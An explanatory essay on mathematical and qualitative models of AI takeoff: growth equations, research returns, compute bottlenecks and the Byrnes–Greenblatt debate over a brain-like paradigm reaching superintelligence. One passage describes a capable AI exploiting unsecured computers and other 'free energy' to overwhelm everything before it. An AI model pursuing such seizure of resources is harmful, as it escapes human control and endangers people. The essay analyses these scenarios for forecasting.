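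$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}$$

Here p is the share of the work they can divide. If 90% of research is routine and 10% is serial insight, a hundred workers make it about nine times as fast, and adding more can never make it more than ten times as fast. Liang accepts that an AI could also think faster. One that thought 100 times as fast as a person could get through a year's worth of serial insight in a few days.

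The best design in the study by Liu and colleagues developed in sequence. One agent added the vector to the matrix memory, another changed what the vector represented, and a third rescaled the corrections. The next version updated the matrix first, which improved text prediction but made the other two scores worse. That result led another agent to try updating the vector first, which produced the winning design. The transformer also built on an earlier step, the use of attention inside recurrent networks.

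Parallel work can remove most of the waiting even when discoveries must come in order. Suppose a new architecture needs four insights in sequence, and each week-long attempt has a 1% chance of finding the next one. A single researcher would need 400 weeks on average, or nearly eight years. A hundred researchers who make independent attempts and share each insight once it is found would need about six weeks, and a thousand would need about four. More researchers therefore do help, contrary to Liang's conclusion, although Liang is right that nobody could finish in less than four weeks.

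This reply assumes that the researchers try different things. A hundred copies of one model might have the same idea in the same week, and the similar blueprints that Khadangi collected suggest that even models from different companies could have overlapping ideas. Liu and colleagues ran their search again without the guidance from different disciplines. Its best design came on the 22nd of 80 attempts, while the original search was still improving at the 68th and reached about twice the score. Luck may explain part of the difference between two runs, but varied guidance looks like an easy way to make the copies' ideas less alike. The hundred researchers would also need enough chips for a hundred experiments a week.

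Liang's formal model is about the human effort needed to direct AI. In that model, a decision is novel if the AI can't guess what the person wants. Liang acknowledges that the model doesn't cover an AI that sets its own goals, so the claim about self-improvement is an extra assumption rather than a result. Liang expects that AI able to learn during a task is most likely to break the model, and thinks such AI would itself require an architectural breakthrough.

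## How do mathematical models of takeoff treat breakthroughs?

Liang's doubt about adding more AI researchers corresponds to an exponent in the equations economists use for takeoff, which sets how much extra researchers help. Most of these equations descend from Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation. They represent progress as smooth and have no term for a new architecture. We can add a breakthrough with a line or two of algebra, but its effect depends heavily on where in the equations we put it.

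### The standard model

Let A be the level of AI software, which in most of these models means its algorithmic efficiency. Let L be the amount of research labor. Apart from a constant that sets the units, the proportional growth rate of A is

$$g = L^{\lambda} \times A^{-\beta}$$

The exponent λ measures the returns to labor. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, the gain is smaller because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and software becomes four times as good, the same team improves it at half the previous percentage rate.

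While people do the research, steady progress needs a growing workforce. For g to stay constant, the rise in L^λ must cancel the fall in A^−β, so A must grow λ/β times as fast as L. The ratio λ/β is the returns parameter, r.

Full automation ties labor to software. A fixed stock of chips can run a number of AI researchers proportional to A, so A can take the place of L:

$$g = A^{\lambda} \times A^{-\beta} = A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

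If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and growth speeds up as software improves. If λ is smaller, software keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last unless the stock of chips grows. A passage quoted in the LessWrong post *the ai explosion might never happen* calls this slowdown a "software fizzle".

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) puts numbers into this model, using estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three areas of AI research. The central values of r are between 1.2 and 1.9, and the averages are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. With these averages, if the first doubling of A takes 4.5 months, each later one takes 76% as long as the one before, and after about a year and a half progress is ten times as fast as at the start. This assumes that r stays at these levels and that nothing else slows progress.

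The estimates are very uncertain. Only one of the three areas has a 90% credible interval entirely above 1, and the widest interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71. A λ of 1.40 is also strange, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. Ord assumes that λ is at most 1. If we halve both exponents, r stays the same, but the tenfold speed-up takes about 32 months instead of 17. So r determines whether growth accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β.

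### Adding a breakthrough

The simplest way to add a breakthrough is to raise A all at once. Suppose AI already does all the research, β is 0.5, and a new architecture makes software ten times as efficient. The company can now run ten times as many AI researchers, but the remaining ideas are harder to find:

| | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| r before the breakthrough | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Effect of ten times as many AI researchers | 2.51× | 3.98× |
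| Effect of harder ideas | 0.32× | 0.32× |
| Later growth rate, compared with before | 0.79× | 1.26× |
| r after the breakthrough | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The breakthrough raises the level of software tenfold but changes its growth rate by only about a quarter, up or down. It moves the company further along the path it was already on, so if growth was slowing before, it keeps slowing from a higher level.

Automation has a much larger effect in this model. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies employ thousands of people. A thousandfold rise in L multiplies the growth rate by 16 if λ is 0.4 and by 63 if λ is 0.6. These figures don't account for any shortage of chips for experiments, and the rise would be spread over the years in which AI took over more of the work.

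The calculation in the table implicitly assumes that a jump in A makes ideas as hard to find as a slow climb to the same level would. Under that assumption, with a fixed human workforce, a tenfold jump would cut the later growth rate to about a third. The 7.2-fold gain that Ho and colleagues attribute to the transformer would have cut it by more than 60%, but they found no such slowdown after 2017. The number of researchers was growing quickly, which could have hidden some of the slowdown, but the transformer also gave researchers a new set of things to improve.

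If a new architecture brings enough fresh ideas to leave research no harder than before, the tenfold jump multiplies later growth by 2.5 or 4.0, depending on λ, rather than 0.79 or 1.26. But r still doesn't change, so if it was below 1, growth would start to fade again as researchers used up the new ideas.

A breakthrough could also change the exponents. A new architecture might open so many lines of research that ideas run out more slowly, which would lower β. Or it might let AI researchers learn from one another's work and duplicate less of it, which would raise λ.

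If a company has a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.5, its r is 0.8. A new architecture that lowers β to 0.3 raises r to 1.33. To isolate the effect of this change, the table leaves out any immediate jump in software and sets the first doubling at six months with or without the new architecture.

| Doublings of A | Time if r stays at 0.8 | Time if r rises to 1.33 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 12.4 months | 11.6 months |
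| 10 | 7.0 years | 3.7 years |
| 20 | 20.9 years | 5.6 years |

After a year the two paths differ by less than a month, too little to detect in noisy data, but by the twentieth doubling they differ by 15 years. A breakthrough that raises r past 1 could therefore look unimpressive when it arrives, while a tenfold jump in A might have no lasting effect on the growth rate.

### The same discovery at two speeds

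To find how many years of progress a jump is worth, we divide its logarithm by the logarithm of the yearly improvement. At an improvement of 6 times a year, close to the rate Chan and colleagues assume, a tenfold breakthrough is worth

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 6} \approx 1.3 \text{ years}$$

If automated research made progress ten times as fast, the same breakthrough would equal 0.13 years of progress, or just under seven weeks, so it would be a much smaller break in the trend.

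The starting rate of progress matters less than how much research speeds up. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of progress in leading models of about 3 to 10 times a year. A tenfold breakthrough equals 2.1 years of progress at the lowest rate and one year at the highest. Once research is ten times as fast, the same breakthrough equals only a tenth as much time. To equal ten years of progress, the standard AI Impacts used for other technologies, a breakthrough would have to improve efficiency about 60-million-fold at today's rate of 6 times a year.

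An older blog post, *takeoff speed simple asymptotics in a toy model*, describes an extreme case in which an AI system's progress consists entirely of breakthroughs. In January they arrive about a week apart, by 20 March there is one a day, and late on 29 March there is one every second. By then no single breakthrough would stand out from the trend. The post presents this as what believers in an intelligence explosion expect, then questions whether growth would be exponential.

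A breakthrough would be even harder to notice from model releases. At ten times today's pace, software would improve 88-fold in the three months it takes to train a leading model. If a discovery added another tenfold gain, the next release would be 880 times as efficient as the last one, instead of 88 times. On a logarithmic scale, two-thirds of that improvement would have happened without the discovery.

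This makes the breakthrough less surprising only because everything around it is moving so fast. People who need a year to adapt to a tenfold improvement would still need a year. The comparison also assumes the discovery is the same size whenever it is made, but a later discovery, made with more chips, could be larger.

### Models in which progress is smooth

In Tom Davidson's 2023 compute-centric framework, AI can do more kinds of work as the product of available computation and software efficiency rises. Software efficiency improves steadily with research effort. The average rate of improvement includes gains from past architectural changes, but the framework does not model the next one as a separate event.

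Davidson's later work at Forethought focuses on software. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. According to Ord, it considers AI systems that keep adjusting their architecture and training process, where each adjustment makes the next generation slightly faster to train and run. The architecture in this scenario changes constantly, but in small steps.

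A 2026 paper by Davidson and three economists models AI that can already do research as well as a person, using a variable, A, for how efficiently that AI runs. If reaching that level takes a new architecture, the discovery happens before the period the model covers, so we can't use the model to determine whether a breakthrough has to come first. The model applies equally well to improved transformers and to any architecture that might replace them.

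In the AI Futures Model, which Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues released in December 2025 and later updated, AI first automates coding, then "research taste" (the skill of choosing which experiments to run), and finally goes far beyond human researchers. Better taste makes each experiment more productive, so a talent for finding new architectures would count as research taste. But the model represents that talent as a higher rate of progress and doesn't predict when any particular discovery will happen.

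Chan and colleagues include new paradigms among the software advances that raise A, but they say it is "frustratingly" unclear how A should weigh greater efficiency against new abilities. This is a serious gap for our question. Suppose a new architecture let a model learn from experience as a human researcher does. If no amount of extra computation would give a transformer that ability, we couldn't express the breakthrough as a rise in efficiency of any size.

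Ord similarly criticizes models that measure efficiency, saying they describe an "efficiency explosion", or a labor explosion, rather than an intelligence explosion. He doubts that current architectures would succeed at tasks with no clear way of scoring the answer, even with unlimited computation.

### Models with a ceiling

Ord writes the growth equation as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^{r}$$

where his r stands for 1 + λ − β, not λ/β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, his r is 1.1 and the usual one is 1.2, but both definitions cross 1 at the same point. Above that point, the equation has A reaching infinity on a definite date.

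Nobody expects A to literally reach infinity by a fixed date, and Ord shows that this result depends on treating the feedback as continuous. A real loop has a generation time, which is how long an improvement takes to go around the loop once and contribute to the next one. If that time cannot approach zero, A remains finite at every date, however large each improvement is.

He illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In the model, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster computers, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, and computer speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four still take 3.75 years, but every later one takes three months. Computers then become 16 times as fast each year, but this growth is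 only exponential, so their speed never becomes infinite.

Ord therefore thinks an explosion would probably go through several phases. Progress would accelerate as AI shortened the generation time, then become a fast exponential once that time could not get any shorter, and finally level off near some ceiling. One possible ceiling is the limit of the algorithmic paradigm, because even the best possible neural network might use its chips far less efficiently than some other kind of system.

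An architectural breakthrough fits here as something that raises the ceiling and lets growth resume. But while changes to the software around a model can take effect in seconds, a new architecture doesn't help research until someone has trained a capable model on it.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, builds the ceiling into the equations. His reproduction number works like the k of Fermi's reactor, with improvements to AI in place of splitting atoms, and the threshold is again 1. In simplified form, it is

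$$R = \frac{G\,(X-x)}{\beta}$$

Here x is AI capability and X is the ceiling of the present paradigm. G is the boost to research from a small rise in capability, minus whatever fails in testing or never reaches the next system. Burtsev's β also describes how hard further progress becomes, but it controls how steeply the difficulty rises near the ceiling.

If G is 3, β is 2 and the ceiling is 1, then R is 0.45 when capability reaches 0.7, and the loop is fading. A breakthrough that raises the ceiling to 1.7 increases R to 1.5 before capability changes. Burtsev concludes that AI could go through several bursts of self-amplification, each ending as a paradigm reaches its ceiling and the next beginning with a new discovery.

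Burtsev's simulations also show that a fast transition from human-level AI to superintelligence doesn't require a breakthrough. He assumed that the present paradigm could reach superintelligence, placing human-level AI at half the paradigm's ceiling and superintelligence at 80% of it. He kept the ceiling fixed and varied only the strength of the feedback. The time between the two levels fell from 72 years with no feedback to 53, 12, 2.7 and 0.45 years as the feedback strengthened. But we have no data on which of these strengths is realistic, and Burtsev presents the runs as illustrations rather than forecasts.

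Discoveries can also spread between companies. If two companies each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and each passes on improvements worth another 0.4 to the other, the pair has an R of 1.1. Sharing improvements therefore amplifies feedback loops that would fade if the companies were isolated. Google shared a discovery in this way when it published the transformer.

### When AI improves only some of the parts

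Cunningham and colleagues think AI will very likely be better at some parts of AI research than others, which would produce "growth spurts". They expect AI to help most with ideas that take few resources to check, such as ways to make a model run faster, and less with ideas that take many, such as new architectures.

Suppose training a model takes 100 units of computation. Half of them depend on the efficiency of the code and half on the architecture, and AI can improve only the code. If AI makes the code ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 to 55, and even perfect code could only bring it down to 50. Progress looks explosive at first, then stalls because the architecture hasn't changed.

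Suppose a new architecture cuts its own share from 50 units to 5. If it is discovered before AI has improved the code, the total falls from 100 to 55, a gain of 1.8 times. If it is discovered afterwards, the total falls from 55 to 10, a gain of 5.5 times. The second gain is three times as large because AI has already removed most of the other 50 units.

Lopsided automated research makes a breakthrough larger, which works against the earlier result that fast automated research makes a breakthrough of a given size less noticeable. If the code has already hit its limit, progress will also have slowed, so the jump will stand out more.

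### How strong is the loop today?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress in AI capabilities would keep accelerating if the supply of human labor and chips stopped growing. Their condition for this is that the product of three quantities is greater than 1.

- The return to research, which is close to r, comes out at about 1, because software efficiency and the effort going into it have both roughly tripled each year.
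- The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5. This is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index when the computation behind it grows 2.7-fold.
- The response of research effort to capability is almost unknown. For the product to exceed 1, it has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each index point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Switching to Opus 4.8 would meet the condition only if it made Anthropic's research 15% more productive.

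Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated the actual figure at 9%. They started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which appeared in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded. The fourfold figure comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high, which would make the 9% too high as well.

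Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, was more skeptical in September 2026, estimating that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. By contrast, a response of 9% a point would have to rise by less than a factor of two. Much of the difference could come from the choice of survey. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Using that range in the same calculation gives a response of 2% to 4% a point, so the loop would have to be roughly 3.5 to 7 times as strong.

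Naam also points to OpenAI's records of real research tasks. Its models completed tasks of about 15 minutes without help 80% of the time, whereas benchmarks suggest they can handle tasks of several hours. He accepts that the benchmarks involve different kinds of task. July's results were similar to the average for the first seven months of 2026. One company's flat results don't rule out the acceleration METR measured at Anthropic, but OpenAI's records do suggest that benchmark scores exaggerate how much research AI can do alone.

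He expects autonomous self-improvement to arrive eventually, but doubts that it would run away "without a major conceptual breakthrough". In the standard model's terms, he thinks the loop will die out unless a discovery changes the model's parameters.

The loop could also cross the threshold without a discovery, because its strength can change. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In Anthropic's informal staff polls, the reported gain doubled between Mythos 5 and a newer internal model. That doubling would meet the 15% threshold if the newer model scored no more than about five points higher. However, the polls are very weak evidence.

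### Could a shortage of chips stop it?

The answer depends partly on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce chips by designing better experiments. If it is below 1, extra researchers soon run out of useful things to do. An invented example, in which labor and chips start out equally important, shows the difference:

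| Research labor, with chips fixed | Research effort if σ = 2 | Research effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10× | 4.3× | 1.8× |
| 100× | 30× | 1.98× |
| 1,000× | 266× | 2.0× |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the behavior of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If a company responds by buying far more computation per researcher, computation and researchers are probably good substitutes.

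Their simplest version gave a σ of 2.58. When they accounted for experiments needing more computation as the leading models grow, the estimate fell to −0.10. σ cannot be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

These results lead to opposite forecasts. If σ is above 1, an explosion depends on the balance between λ and β, as in the standard model. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because human researchers alone could then have produced an explosion.

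The data can't settle the matter, because there are only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research computation was always a third of its training computation. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computation in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio would do little harm if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over time, the error could badly distort the second result.

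A more efficient architecture might not remove the bottleneck on experiments. If it makes every training run ten times as efficient, each experiment needs less compute, but the company will also want to train a final model that is effectively ten times as large. It can then run only as many experiments near that scale as before. An architecture would help more if the company could reliably predict how large versions would behave by testing small ones. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so the smallest tests would have badly understated it.

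### When a new architecture changes the parameters

All these estimates come from the recent history of AI, which has mostly involved transformers and rapidly growing computation. Chan and colleagues warn that this could make the estimates of r too high. Some of the efficiency gains credited to research may have been due to the extra chips that brought out the transformer's advantage. If the supply of chips stopped growing, the same amount of research might achieve less.

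The usual assumption is that capability equals A × T, where T is training computation. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme alternative, in which capability equals T multiplied by whichever is smaller, A or T. If both are 100, capability is 10,000 under either rule. If AI researchers then raise A to 1,000, capability rises tenfold under the usual rule, but under the alternative it doesn't rise until the company gets more chips. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to keep scaling, and might find other kinds if the supply of chips were fixed.

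A new architecture could also improve AI software without increasing the number of AI researchers. The standard model assumes that this number rises in proportion to A. But existing estimates of r measure training efficiency, while the number of researchers depends more directly on how much compute the models need to run. Suppose a new architecture needs much less compute to train but five times as much to run. The same chips would support a fifth as many AI researchers, and with λ at 0.6 their combined research effort would fall by 62%, unless each researcher was also more capable.

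The 15% threshold would move too, because it depends on how much capability current models gain from added computation. If a new architecture gained 12 index points from the same increase in computation that gives transformers 6.5, each point would have to raise research effort by only about 8%, so a response of 9% would be enough. A breakthrough could therefore start a self-sustaining acceleration even if each point helped researchers no more than before. An architecture that scaled less steeply would raise the threshold, but developers would have little reason to adopt it unless it had other advantages.

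Researchers would then have to measure the parameters again. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by comparing the growth of software efficiency with the growth of research effort, which works only while software efficiency grows at a roughly steady rate. They leave measurement under unsteady growth to future work. Growth would be least steady just after a breakthrough, and if progress were ten times as fast as today, a company could make a decade's worth of improvements to the new architecture before anyone had a full year of data.

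## If the breakthrough came first, would takeoff be sudden?

In *Foom & Doom 1* (June 2025), Steven Byrnes argues that a new kind of AI could go from obscurity to superintelligence in two years or less, without help from automated research. His scenario resembles Bostrom's case of the missing insight, but Byrnes names what he thinks is missing, the learning algorithm of the human brain, and guesses how quickly AI would advance once somebody found it. Ryan Greenblatt, who expects a slower takeoff, replied at length in the comments.

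### The missing algorithm

Byrnes starts from the fact that a person can found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue, dealing with each new problem as it comes. He thinks language models will never manage this without people assigning tasks and keeping the project on track, however much developers scale them up.

The brain proves that some algorithm can do it. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Byrnes believes they all run more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts out knowing almost nothing. The plan for the whole brain also has to fit into a fairly small genome, so the algorithm can't be enormously complicated. Yet with this one design, barely changed since our ancestors lived on the savanna, humans invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes says language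 models lack this "simple(ish) core of intelligence".

Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the six layers do. Byrnes argues that if one of them were correct and complete, programmers could turn it into software with human abilities. Nobody has come close, so he concludes that the algorithm has not been found yet.

The brain is good evidence that a better learning algorithm is possible, especially for learning from little data, but weaker evidence that the algorithm is very different from a transformer. One commenter, who had built models of another part of the brain, thought the cortex and the transformer do roughly the same thing: build a predictive model of the world. In that case, the first AGI might be a language model with some extra parts. Another commenter pointed out that several rivals to the transformer, including Mamba, match its performance without clearly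 beating it, and concluded that most gains come from scale. A third replied that the rivals might all share a limitation because they share the same general approach.

### From one graphics card to superintelligence

Byrnes guesses that a brain-like system could learn from scratch to think at human level and speed on about one gaming graphics card. That would take less than a thousandth of the computation used to train the leading language models of 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the new system would need at most about 2 × 10²².

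He doesn't defend this estimate in the essay. One commenter put the computation of a human brain over a lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, 15 times his figure. That would cost about $200,000 in 2025, still very little for an AI company. Another commenter argued that counting operations is misleading, because the brain is especially good at moving signals between distant neurons and today's chips are not. This commenter estimated that matching one brain would take thousands of chips, but the estimate came from an AI model and the commenter had not checked it.

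Byrnes also expects very little research to be left once the new paradigm does anything impressive. He guesses 0 to 30 person-years, where a person-year is one researcher's work for a year. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence, has millions of person-years of research over the same range of abilities.

The difference comes from how the two kinds of AI learn. Language models get most of their abilities by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but does little to help them go beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would have to work its way up to human understanding, as AlphaZero did in chess and Go, and for most of that process it would be less useful than a language model. Byrnes thinks that by the time it could do intellectual work that language models can't, its developers would have solved almost all the hard problems.

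He gives the example of Nicaraguan Sign Language, which deaf children created when they had no grammatical language to learn from. A language model trained on text without grammar would not invent a grammar.

A system that reached human level would also have plenty of room to improve. Its developers could give it more neurons, run it faster, make copies, and merge what the copies learn. In a 2026 interview with Liron, host of *Doom Debates*, Byrnes imagined a million human-level AIs running at 100 times human speed. They would do 100 million person-years of thinking in a year.

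Byrnes expects it to take 0 to 2 years to get from "seemingly irrelevant" AI to superintelligence. A training run might last a couple of weeks, because researchers would have made the algorithm fast while it was still a toy. At that speed, they could do about 50 runs in a row in two years. He also doesn't rule out that a single run could turn an unimpressive system into a superintelligent one.

The public might not see the versions in between, in which case everyone outside the project would see a jump. Cheap research creates little pressure to earn revenue, and an engineer might prefer to spend a month making the system much better instead of preparing it for customers.

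### Why self-improvement would hardly matter

Byrnes uses Bostrom's relation between optimization power and recalcitrance to explain why he disagrees with other forecasters. People who expect language models to bring a fast takeoff usually think that recalcitrance is high and rising, but that automated research will raise optimization power even faster. Byrnes expects the new paradigm to have such low recalcitrance that a small human team could reach superintelligence.

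Suppose 15 researchers need two years to do the last 30 person-years of work, and their system becomes an excellent AI researcher after 18 months. If it then makes the work ten times as fast, the remaining six months shrink to about 18 days. Self-improvement shortens the whole process from 24 months to under 19, but the process would have been quick even without it.

If the job takes a million person-years, a company with 1,000 researchers would need 1,000 years to do it without AI. Whether takeoff happened at all would then depend on automated research. So forecasters who think a great deal of work remains have to make self-improvement central to their accounts, while Byrnes can treat it as peripheral.

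Byrnes also disagrees with Yudkowsky, who emphasized how good AI would be at AI research. Byrnes thinks a system would become that good through competence that works equally well in every other field, so it would already have crossed most of the range of capability he is worried about. He accepts that such a system could improve itself further, but questions whether that would matter by then.

### The resources already in place

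The first of the two overhangs in Byrnes's scenario is chips. He expects the world to have enough of them to run hundreds of millions of human-level AIs by the time his algorithm arrives, because companies will have bought them for language models.

If a team is running ten copies of a human-level system, each on its own chip, and rents 100,000 more chips, it can have 10,000 times as many AI workers as soon as it has copied the files. This requires no improvement to the system and no new factory.

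The second overhang is knowledge. Neuroscientists have published roughly 100,000 papers on the details of the brain, but without an overall theory it is hard to tell which details matter. Byrnes thinks that once researchers broadly understood the algorithm, they could look up the brain's solution whenever they got stuck. Greenblatt thinks this is possible but unlikely, particularly before AI can automate AI research.

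The overhang in published neuroscience would reduce the research left to do, while the overhang in installed chips would increase what a finished system could do on its first day. The chips could also make takeoff more gradual, because a company with a huge cluster could get an inefficient early version working long before anyone had one that could run on a single graphics card.

Byrnes extends the idea to "free energy", a term he takes from Yudkowsky and Christiano for the opportunities that a more capable AI could exploit, such as unsecured computers and profitable businesses that nobody has started. Weaker AI systems might use up some of these first. But Byrnes argues that even if takeoff came in three or five stages, at least one stage would open up enough new opportunities for the latest system to overwhelm everything before it.

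How sudden takeoff would be depends heavily on the number of steps. Suppose takeoff multiplies AI capability by a million in equal steps. With three steps, each new system is 100 times as capable as the last, and with five it is 16 times as capable. It would take about 50 steps for each system to be only about a third more capable than the last. Byrnes can't see a new paradigm having that many.

### Would weaker versions come first?

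Greenblatt thinks the new paradigm would develop through many more intermediate steps than Byrnes allows. He argues that somebody will have an incomplete version before anyone has a complete one. Even if the paradigm has a simple core, that core could take a long time to find. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain much of how modern language models work, yet those models took many years to develop.

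Another commenter supported him with an argument from evolution. Natural selection works by small changes, so each part of the brain's algorithm must have been useful when it appeared. If the algorithm contains 20 separate innovations, a team that has found a few of them might have a system that is very expensive to run, or only as capable as an unskilled worker. Finding the rest could take a long time.

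But researchers who copy the brain needn't find its parts in the order they evolved in. Someone who copied a modern steam engine piece by piece might have a useless machine until the last piece was in place, even though engineers developed it through a series of cruder engines that worked. A rat's brain may also contain all the important design ideas. Making it bigger required evolving ways to supply it with blood and protect it from cancer, whereas a programmer could make an AI bigger by changing one number and buying more chips.

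Byrnes agrees that the new paradigm will work badly before it works well. He replies that the bad versions will attract little attention because language models will do everything they can do, only better. This is a fair answer about warning signs, but it also means that much of the gradual progress happens before his two years start. The research could have been improving steadily for decades by then.

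### Mixing the old paradigm with the new

The unfinished versions would be more useful if developers could combine them with language models, as Greenblatt expects they will. He suggests that developers could change a brain-like algorithm so that it also learned by imitation, using perhaps 10²⁶ operations on the best human data, about five times the computation used to train GPT-4. The mixed system would be worth using earlier, at a lower level of ability, so takeoff would be smoother.

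Byrnes thinks imitation would interfere with understanding. If phrase B often follows phrase A in its training data, a language model learns to produce B after A. A person who hears a colleague say something baffling will usually ask what it means. Forcing her to repeat the phrase in similar situations would make it harder for her to understand it. Byrnes doesn't object to a system that learns to predict what people will say, as long as it doesn't automatically say the same thing.

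Greenblatt replied that the label doesn't matter. He argued that people clearly learn a great deal from other people, and that developers only need to find some way to use human data. His argument is stronger, because companies would have a strong commercial reason to try many kinds of mixture, and Byrnes has to argue that none of them would help much. DeepMind's original AlphaGo similarly learned from human games before it improved further. Greenblatt guesses, on circumstantial evidence, that the original AlphaGo passed through the human range much more slowly than the later version that learned entirely from self-play.

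In the interview with Liron, Byrnes compared language models to airplanes and the next paradigm to a rocket. A better heat shield is progress towards a rocket, but it doesn't make airplanes fly better. Research on the new paradigm could similarly advance for years without improving language models.

We don't know whether the two technologies are that different. Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that AGI will probably still use neural networks and deep learning. If he is right, at least some parts should be easy to share.

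### AlphaZero's climb

Byrnes argues that reaching human level is the hard part, using AlphaZero as his example. He says that getting it to play like a skilled human took a lot of work, and making it strongly superhuman took very little more. Greenblatt tried to measure how much work it takes to go from human level to strongly superhuman.

Greenblatt places a skilled Go player about two standard deviations above the median of serious players, ahead of roughly 98% of them. He places strongly superhuman play at 7.5 standard deviations above that median, or three above the best human. AlphaZero seems to have gained two to four standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computation, and Greenblatt concludes that it would need about 30 to 300 times more computation to go from skilled to strongly superhuman play.

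The result depends heavily on the rate of improvement:

| Gain from ten times the computation | Extra computation needed to gain 5.5 standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 24× |
| 3 | 68× |
| 2 | 560× |
| 1.2 | 38,000× |

The last row uses the rate Greenblatt expects in practice around the time AI matches the best humans. He expects a general AI system to improve much more slowly than AlphaZero did.

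Whether a 300-fold increase in computation takes weeks or years depends on how much the first human-level system needs. If Byrnes is right that it needs 2 × 10²² operations, 300 times as much is 6 × 10²⁴, less than a third of what GPT-4 needed in 2022. A large company could start that run the same day. But if the first version is so inefficient that it needs as much computation as GPT-4, the superhuman version would need 6 × 10²⁷ operations. If training computation grew 4.1-fold a year, a developer whose first version already required its largest possible run would need about four more years.

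AlphaZero therefore counts against Byrnes only if the new paradigm needs a lot of compute when it first works. Greenblatt thinks it will, and he expects someone with a very large cluster to train a system that can automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anybody can train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Methods whose gains grow with scale, like those Forethought describes, give developers another reason to test them on big clusters.

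Go also provides evidence for a rapid climb. In one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the world's thousandth-best player to somewhat above the best in roughly 25 hours. But Greenblatt warns that progress within a run can look misleadingly fast. The strongest version used a bigger network and trained for much longer, and Go programs as a whole had taken many years to cross the range of human skill.

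Byrnes compared language models to those older programs and the next paradigm to AlphaGo. Greenblatt pointed out that, by this analogy, language models would first automate a substantial share of human work, and the next paradigm would then overtake the best humans over a year or two using vast amounts of computation. This could still be a sudden takeoff, but in a large company rather than a basement.

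Go is also unusually easy for an AI to master. A program can play millions of games against itself at almost no cost, and every game has a clear winner. A commenter noted that failed experiments are much more expensive in most other fields, although Byrnes would reply that people learn to run companies without millions of practice attempts.

### What would limit the rate?

Byrnes argues that anyone who expects a gradual takeoff should be able to name what would slow it down. A critic might say that extra speed or more copies could make up for a weak algorithm before AI reaches human level, so these advantages would already be in use by then. Byrnes accepts this for any one advantage but not for all of them together. He argues that a gradual takeoff would require an obstacle that lets the new paradigm look impressive but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of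 work, and he can't think of one.

Greenblatt suggests that inefficiency could make takeoff more gradual. An early system might need 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime to match top human experts, though it might do some tasks better than people. Matching the brain's efficiency would take time, and developers might have to wait for more chips in the meantime.

How long it would take depends on which past rate we use. We could use the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues found for language models, but Byrnes estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the core learning algorithm has improved by only about 30% a year since the transformer.

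*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI risk research institute MIRI, gives a much higher figure for how quickly the computation needed to match an existing level of capability falls. One of its calculations gave a 60-fold improvement a year, and its overall forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% confidence interval of 2 to 200. This is the most relevant kind of rate, because Greenblatt's scenario begins with a system that needs a lot of computation, which others then try to match with less. But a commenter on the post objected that a few inefficient models, such as Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1, account for most of the result, and expected the figure to fall close to earlier estimates without them.

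| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Time to remove a thousandfold inefficiency |
|---|---|
| 30% | 26 years |
| 2.8-fold (halving every eight months) | 6.6 years |
| 20-fold | 2.3 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years |

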